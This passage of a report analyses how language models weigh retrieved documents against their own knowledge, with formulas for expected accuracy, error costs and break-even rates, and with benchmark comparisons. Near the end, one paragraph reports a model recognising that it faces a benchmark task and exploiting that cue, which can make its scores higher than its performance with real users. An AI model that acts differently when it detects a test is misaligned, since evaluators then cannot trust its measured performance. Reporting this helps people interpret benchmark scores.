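The models in these three studies are small or old by late-2026 standards. *CUB* (2025), a follow-up by some of the DRUID researchers, includes larger ones. In one test, models judged whether a passage was relevant to a question. Qwen2.5-32B was correct on about 76% of the conflicting passages from DRUID but only 20% of those from CounterFact, while Command A was correct on nearly all of CounterFact's. A model that labels an altered passage irrelevant may be responding to something odd in the passage rather than holding to its prior.

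Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When a single sentence before the question gave a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first gave their own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

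In conversation, a user may similarly ask about a tariff, get an answer from the model's memory, and then paste in the current schedule. A model seems less likely to change an answer it has already given. Well-known facts were also harder to override than obscure ones. In the two-step version of the test, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the new answer for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular.

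Instructions made an even bigger difference. When the prompt told the five models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. When it told them to rely only on the document, they nearly always followed the false sentence. Users can therefore settle many conflicts by saying which source to trust, at least when the document is one plain sentence. Every question in this test came with a false statement, so the test can't measure how often real documents conflict with what current models expect.

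### Why no fixed rule works

A model that repeats whatever it reads will also repeat mistakes. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat one rock a day, because its model had relied on a forum joke and a satirical article. Retrieved documents can also contradict each other. In DRUID, 34% of the claims had evidence both for and against them, and *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous questions lead to contradictory evidence.

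In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) show why neither "always follow the document" nor "always follow memory" can work everywhere. They give a system one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining to answer, and report the average as a percentage. The score depends on π, the share of documents that are right.

Suppose a system that follows documents scores 70 when the documents are right and −65 when they are wrong, close to the measured scores of several methods. It averages 56.5 if 90% of the documents are right and −31 if only 25% are. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the models tested, was right from memory about 43% of the time and wrong about 45%, so relying on memory scores about −1 whatever the documents contain. Following the documents is therefore better than relying on memory only when more than about 47% of them are right.

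The score of any fixed rule, plotted against π, is a straight line. The best achievable score is a curve that never falls below any of these lines, because someone who knows π can switch rules as π changes. A fixed rule can match the best score at some values of π, but not across a bend in the curve.

Measuring how strongly the document and the model's memory disagree doesn't show which is wrong, because the disagreement can be equally large either way. AdaCAD, a form of context-aware decoding, gives the document more weight as the disagreement grows. Pham and Tran tested it on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without a document, but gave it a document that was wrong. The model gave a wrong answer 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% when it read the same documents normally. It also declined to answer more often when reading normally.

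Their alternative collects evidence about each source separately. The model first writes down relevant facts from memory, six times over. Facts that it repeats in most of the runs are more likely to be knowledge than guesses, and a small trained network turns this and other clues into a confidence level. The model then states what the document says and what it remembers. A second trained component estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and the user's estimate of π adjusts the answers that came from the document:

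log adjusted odds = log original odds + log odds of π − log odds of π₀

π₀ is the share of right documents in the training data, 25%. Suppose an answer from the document starts with a 40% chance of being right. If the user expects 90% of documents to be right, the answer's chance rises to about 95%. If the user expects only 10%, it falls to 18%. This adjustment applies the prior odds as in Bayes' rule, except that the user sets the prior for the documents. The system then gives the most probable answer if its chance is above 50%, and otherwise declines to answer.

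Pham and Tran tested the system on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question the same but varies whether its supporting facts are correct, missing, wrong or contradictory. With Qwen, the system scored 45.3 overall, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. When they mixed correct and wrong documents and told the system the true share of correct ones, it beat the best alternative by about 26 points at 25% correct and 21 points at 50%. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the document is already best.

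These comparisons gave the system the right value of π, which a real user would have to estimate. The calibration also carried over poorly to new material. On ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contain an altered fact, the system gave its answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were right.

The reliability of documents also differs from the conflict rate. An encyclopaedia may be right nearly all the time and still rarely contradict a model that has learned most of it. A user with such a source should set π high, even though conflicts are rare.

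### When the exception is the point

People sometimes consult a source or inspect an object because the usual answer may be wrong. A doctor checks whether a headache is the rare dangerous kind, a factory inspects parts to find the defective ones, and a programmer pastes in the new documentation because a command has changed. Conflicts may still be rare in these uses, but they are the reason for doing the task.

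Suppose a factory uses a model to check 10,000 parts, 10 of which are defective. If the model is right on 97% of normal parts and 47% of defective ones, it would catch about five defects, miss about five, and raise about 300 false alarms. Its overall accuracy would be 97%, but the factory cares mostly about the five missed defects and the cost of rechecking the 300 good parts.

GPT-5's results on PriVE-Bench vary by subject, so scores on other subjects are a poor guide to how well a model would work in a hospital or factory. Because even the benchmark's industrial pictures and brain scans contain artificial changes, a hospital or factory would need to test a model on its own confirmed cases, along with normal ones.

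Fact-checking is another such use, and DRUID provides measurements from it. A fact-checking tool that rejects every doubtful-sounding claim is of little use, because some of those claims are true. Given the evidence, Llama reached the right verdict on 87% of the pairs where the evidence refuted the claim, but on only 55% of the pairs where it supported the claim. It called the claim refuted in 14% of the supported pairs. The prior may not explain the whole gap, since Llama also followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from fact-checking sites.

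Conflicts are probably common in law. Pham and Tran tested their system on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, and the model's own knowledge was wrong on 60% of them, worse than chance. Combining that knowledge with the statutes hurt performance. With Qwen, their system scored 2.0, while the same model scored 11.4 by simply reading the text. When the system assumed that 99% of documents were right, its score rose to 8.8.

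Facts that change over time may be especially hard to correct. Augenstein describes experiments in which models were less likely to update facts that change regularly than facts that never change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by how often editors had revised a subject's database entry, but that test mostly covered films and books, whose directors and authors stay the same. If Augenstein's result holds for current models, they may be least likely to accept documents about prices, office-holders and software commands, which people often look up because they have changed.

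## Estimating ordinary reliability from test scores

Someone who knows how a model scores on conflict and control items, and roughly how often conflicts occur in a particular use, can estimate how often the model will be right in that use. With q as the conflict rate:

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on control items + q × accuracy on conflict items

The models tested by Alzahrani and colleagues averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on edited ones. Those two scores give:

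| Conflict rate | Expected accuracy | Share of all errors that occur on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.2% | 6% |
| 10% | 87.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 70.6% | 86% |

The scores are 42.1 points apart, so each extra percentage point of conflicts lowers expected accuracy by about 0.42 points. If 1% of pictures are conflicts, closing the whole gap would raise accuracy from 91.2% to 91.6%. Fixing one in 20 errors on normal pictures would raise it by about as much.

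### Weighting errors by their cost

That comparison counts every error equally. If some errors do more harm than others, the useful figure is the expected cost of an input:

expected cost = (1 − q) × error rate on control items × cost of a control error + q × error rate on conflict items × cost of a conflict error

With the same scores and a conflict rate of 1%, the model would make about 832 errors on normal pictures and 51 on conflicts out of 10,000 pictures. If an error on a conflict does about 16 times as much harm as an error on a normal picture, the two groups do equal harm in total. If it does 100 times as much, the 51 errors account for 86% of the total harm.

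The factory that checks 10,000 parts is a case like this, since its model raises about 300 false alarms and misses about five of the 10 defects. Suppose it costs $2 to recheck a good part and $1,000 to deal with a defective one that reaches a customer. The false alarms cost about $600 and the missed defects about $5,300, so the missed defects make up fewer than 2% of the errors but 90% of the cost.

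Some conflict errors are cheap, though. A person who walks 50 metres to a car wash without the car loses a minute or two.

### Rankings that depend on the use

The better of two models can also depend on the conflict rate. On CORE-100, whose paired questions differ in whether an unstated requirement applies, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 100% of conflict items and over-corrected on 18% of control items. The figures for DeepSeek R1 were 96% and 12%. Claude was therefore 4 points better on conflict items and 6 points worse on control items, which makes it more accurate overall only if

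q × 4 > (1 − q) × 6

Claude leads DeepSeek R1 when the requirement applies in more than 60% of cases. At 50%, DeepSeek R1 leads 92% to 91%, and at 80%, Claude leads 96.4% to 94.4%.

The threshold is approximate. Using the scores to one decimal place moves it to 64%, and if DeepSeek R1's true over-correction rate were 15%, it would be 43%. A difference of 3 points is well within the uncertainty of a test with 100 scenarios. Some comparisons hold at any conflict rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, did slightly better than R1 on both kinds of item.

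The threshold also depends on how bad each error is. If missing a requirement is ten times as bad as applying one that isn't there, Claude is the better choice when the requirement applies in more than 13% of cases.

To use any of these thresholds, a developer has to decide which questions to count. Very few questions about whether to walk or drive a short distance involve a car that has to be at the destination, but nearly all of those from people who want their car washed do. A general assistant and an assistant for a chain of car washes could therefore need different models, even though both get the same question from car owners. The car-wash chain should also use the scores for presence items, which are much lower than the overall scores for some models.

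### Break-even rates for fixes

The same reasoning applies to a prompt or training method that helps on conflict items but does harm elsewhere. Suppose it adds g points to accuracy on conflict items and takes h points off accuracy on control items. It gains q × g points overall and loses (1 − q) × h, so it is worth using when

q > h / (g + h)

When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list the conditions for reaching the goal, its accuracy rose 0.4 points on conflict items and fell 4.9 on controls. The break-even rate is 4.9/5.3, or about 92%, so the prompt would make the model less accurate in almost any use. If missed requirements were ten times as bad as over-corrections, the break-even rate would fall to 55%. By the same formula, the break-even rates for context-aware decoding are 73% on real documents and 44% on altered ones.

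A fix that lowers accuracy on conflict items but raises it on controls improves overall accuracy only when conflicts are rarer than the break-even rate. The same prompt lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on HOB's conflict items by 9.9 points and raised it on the controls by 29.8 points. By those figures, it helps whenever conflicts make up less than about 75% of cases, although HOB's grading of control items was not very reliable.

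When conflicts are rare, a very small loss of accuracy on normal pictures can cancel a fix's benefit. Warning models about altered pictures raised accuracy on *CounterCount*'s edited pictures by 4.3 points and hardly affected the normal ones. In a use where 1% of pictures are conflicts, that gain adds 0.043 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 0.044 points on normal pictures would cancel it. One extra mistake on the test's 554 normal items lowers a model's accuracy on them by 0.18 points. A developer choosing a prompt for one model therefore can't tell from a test of this size whether the warning would help or hurt in such a use.

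### Where the estimate can go wrong

The formula changes only the mix of items. It assumes that conflicts and ordinary inputs are each as hard in ordinary use as in the test, and that people ask about both the way the testers did.

Conflicts vary a lot in difficulty. The models in *CounterCount* averaged 82% accuracy on edited pictures of housing and 20% on edited pictures of bugs. If a tenth of the inputs are conflicts and accuracy on normal pictures stays at 91.6%, expected overall accuracy is 90.6% when the conflicts are as hard as the housing pictures and 84.4% when they are as hard as the bug pictures.

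The type of change matters as well. Most real dogs with an unusual number of legs have lost one, and models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed. The 49.5% average includes many pictures with added parts, which were easier, so it is probably too high for a vet's photographs. Conflicts in a test can also be easier to see than natural ones, because image editors can put the changed part in full view, while a real photograph may leave it in shadow. But if testers kept only the items that a strong model failed, the test conflicts are harder than typical ones and the estimate will be too low.

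Many inputs are neither conflicts nor controls. For example, a model has no particular expectation about the number of people in a holiday photograph. If a use includes many inputs like this, the formula needs a third term for them, with its own accuracy.

Users may give a model facts that the test left out, which should raise its accuracy on conflicts. They may also leave out facts that the test supplied, as participants did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. A developer can account for both by measuring accuracy in conversations with users and using those figures in the formula.

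Some errors do no harm because the user catches them. The developer can account for this by multiplying each error rate by the share of errors that go unnoticed. If 10% of 1,000 pictures are conflicts, the *CounterCount* scores imply about 76 errors on normal pictures and 51 on conflicts. Suppose users catch half of the errors on normal pictures but only a tenth of those on conflicts, because "four legs" sounds right to anyone who hasn't looked closely. That leaves about 38 unnoticed errors on normal pictures and 45 on conflicts, so conflicts account for more than half of the unnoticed errors. Car owners could instead catch a larger share of the conflict errors, since they know where their car is.

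An average also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or repeated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants. For one prompt, the models had to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every variant in a group and every repeated run. A company that runs the same check every day needs the second kind of figure, because a model that always fails on one product may still have a very good average.

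### Whether conflict scores add to a measure of general ability

If the models that are best at everything else are also best on conflict items, a conflict score won't help much in choosing between models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues developed a way to check this for safety tests. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and the score on each safety test. The correlation is 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

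One of the tests, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, so it resembles a test of conflict items. Its correlation with capability was 0.81 for chat models, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between ordinary capability benchmarks, so TruthfulQA seems to have measured mostly general ability.

BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions in which a stereotype suggests an answer but the text doesn't settle it, so a model should say that the answer is unknown. Another version of the questions adds the deciding fact. Scores had a correlation with capability of 0.77 when the fact was included and −0.37 when it was missing. More capable models were better at using a stated fact but no better at declining to guess without one. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently, but the contrast shows why testers should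 report results on ambiguous questions separately.

#### SimpleBench and the capability indices

SimpleBench is the closest to a conflict test of the benchmarks that researchers regularly compare with general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it in *SimpleBench* as 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component accounted for about half of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. SimpleBench had a weight of 0.27 in that component, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. SimpleBench scores therefore rise with general ability about as much as scores on hard science questions do.

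However, SimpleBench is only a rough substitute for a conflict test. It has no matched control items, and its standard prompt includes an instruction to choose the most realistic answer, which may help models avoid the traps.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Squaring this gives about 0.53, so one benchmark's ranking typically accounts for about half of the variation in another's. The median correlation with the group's capability index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks, was 0.90 (range 0.46 to 0.96). These correlations are probably too high to apply to a choice between this year's models. The index includes the benchmarks it is compared with, and some comparisons cover models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

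A shared component may arise because models have one underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers are working on many separate skills at once. Epoch AI notes that the scores would look much the same in both cases. It also found a second, weaker component. Several Claude models scored high on it; they were good at tasks that involve operating software and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This is slight evidence that the skills are separate. If they are, general progress won't necessarily improve results on conflict items unless developers work on them.

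#### Conflict tests compared with their own controls

On CORE-100, models that did well on conflict items usually did well on controls too, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 across the ten models. In the riddle test by Fascendini and colleagues, the correlation between scores on genuine and altered riddles was about −0.30 across nine models, so doing well on genuine riddles did not mean a model would do well on altered ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the models had memorised some of the genuine riddles, while CORE-100's scenarios were new.

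Neither figure is reliable with so few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, describes two safety scores that had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which seemed to show a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

The audit also suggests that over-correction should be scored separately. In one of the tests, models judged whether records of an agent's actions were safe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records correctly judged harmless correlated at only 0.16. General ability was therefore a weak predictor of how often a model raised a false alarm.

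Pictures are the clearest case where a general ranking would mislead. Sonnet 5 did best of the 16 models on *CounterCount*'s normal pictures but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, well behind two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Ability still mattered somewhat, since larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family.

A high rank on a general index doesn't guarantee good results in ordinary use either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

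#### An older method for separating the two

Image researchers faced a similar problem before the current generation of models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Classifiers that were more accurate on the standard test were also more accurate on new photographs, so a higher score on the new photographs didn't show that a classifier coped better with change. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard one, and measured how far each classifier was above or below it:

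effective robustness = accuracy on the changed set − accuracy predicted from the standard set

Testers could measure effective robustness on conflict items in the same way. Suppose models that score 92% on control items usually score about 50% on conflict items. A model that scores 92% on control items and 60% on conflict items then has an effective robustness of 10 points, which general ability as measured by the controls doesn't explain.

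Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. For one set of new photographs, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to blur, noise and similar damage, and −0.05 with effective robustness to deliberate attacks. Classifiers that coped well with artificially altered pictures were hardly any better with naturally different ones. This result may not carry over to conflict items, which change what a picture shows rather than degrade it. It is still a good reason to check scores on edited pictures against scores on natural conflicts, such as photographs of three-legged dogs.

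### What a rising score shows once items are public

When a question and its answer spread online, both can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has often seen "drive" as the answer to the car-wash question comes to expect that answer, so the question is no longer a conflict item for that model. The version in which the car is already at the car wash becomes a conflict item instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the viral question may have raised scores on CORE-100's conflict items. Their paired scoring partly corrects for this, because a model that has only learned to say "drive" will get the controls wrong.

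Models can also recognise a test without having seen its answers. In one example from Senior SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks based on real projects, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it was working on "a benchmark task with an intentionally introduced bug" and decided to compare the code with an earlier version to find the change (Snorkel AI, 2026). A model that recognises a trick question has good reason to expect an unusual answer. It may therefore be more accurate on the test than with real users, whose questions give no sign of a trick.

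Scores can rise quickly even if no answers leak, especially when testers have chosen items that a particular model fails. Taori and colleagues describe Swag, a common-sense test filtered in this way. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. On a set of photographs that one classifier had got wrong, better classifiers gained at least 8 points for each additional point of accuracy on the standard test. The items had been hard mainly for models like the one used to choose them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that models now take months to saturate tests that were meant to be challenging for years.

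SimpleBench shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in scores. Doroshenko reports that Claude Fable took the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives the human average as 83.7%, which was higher than any tested model's score when Claude Fable led but is lower than Claude Fable 5.1's.

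But the human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, so neither 81.9% nor 86.6% is clearly different from it. SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private, so leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the rise. Developers can still train models on similar trick questions, but that training might not help much with problems that don't look like trick questions.

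New items made in the same way can help separate these explanations. If a model scores 90% on the old public items and 65% on new ones that people find equally easy, much of the 25-point difference probably comes from exposure to the old ones. Control items can reveal a different problem. Suppose accuracy on conflict items rises from 50% to 80% between two versions of a model, while accuracy on controls falls from 92% to 65%. Selectivity has only risen from 0.42 to 0.45, so the change is mostly that the new version gives the unusual answer more often, whether or not it is correct.

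Kelly and colleagues publish only about 20% of their prompts to guard against leaks. They wrote new starting prompts in May and June 2026, gave each of five models four tries at each prompt, and kept the prompts that produced at least one error in those 20 attempts. The models may therefore have answered many of the prompts correctly almost every time from the start. This makes the best models' scores of 96% to 98% in November weaker evidence of rapid progress than they would be if every model had failed every prompt at first.

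### What a report of a test should contain

To apply a conflict test to a particular use, a reader needs more than the headline score:

| What to report | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on conflict and control items separately, with the number of items and margins of error | Put both into the formula and see how uncertain the result is |
| The prior-following rate and the rate of other errors | Tell reliance on the prior from poor counting or reading |
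| Scores for each kind of conflict, such as missing and added parts | Use the kinds that occur in their own work |
| How the testers chose the items, and which models they used to filter them | Judge whether the conflicts are harder than natural ones |
| The exact prompt, answer format, reasoning setting, model version and number of runs | Check whether they would use the model in the same way |
| When the items became public, and scores on newer private ones | Judge how much of the score could come from exposure |
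| How many people took the test, what they were told and how long they had | Decide whether the items are clear and how firm the human score is |

The reader has to supply the conflict rate and the costs. One way to estimate the rate is to check a random sample of past inputs by hand. Six conflicts in 300 inputs suggest a rate of about 2%, though the true rate could easily be between 1% and 4%. If none of the 300 inputs contains a conflict, the rate could still be as high as about 1%.

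That uncertainty hardly affects overall accuracy. With the *CounterCount* scores, accuracy is 91.6% at a rate of zero and 91.2% at a rate of 1%. It matters much more to the factory, because missed defects cost about $5,300 for every 10,000 parts if one part in 1,000 is defective, but about $53,000 if one in 100 is. A sample of 300 parts would average about three defects at the higher rate and usually contain none at the lower one, but it could quite possibly contain exactly one at either rate. The factory would therefore do better to use its records of past defects or check thousands of parts.
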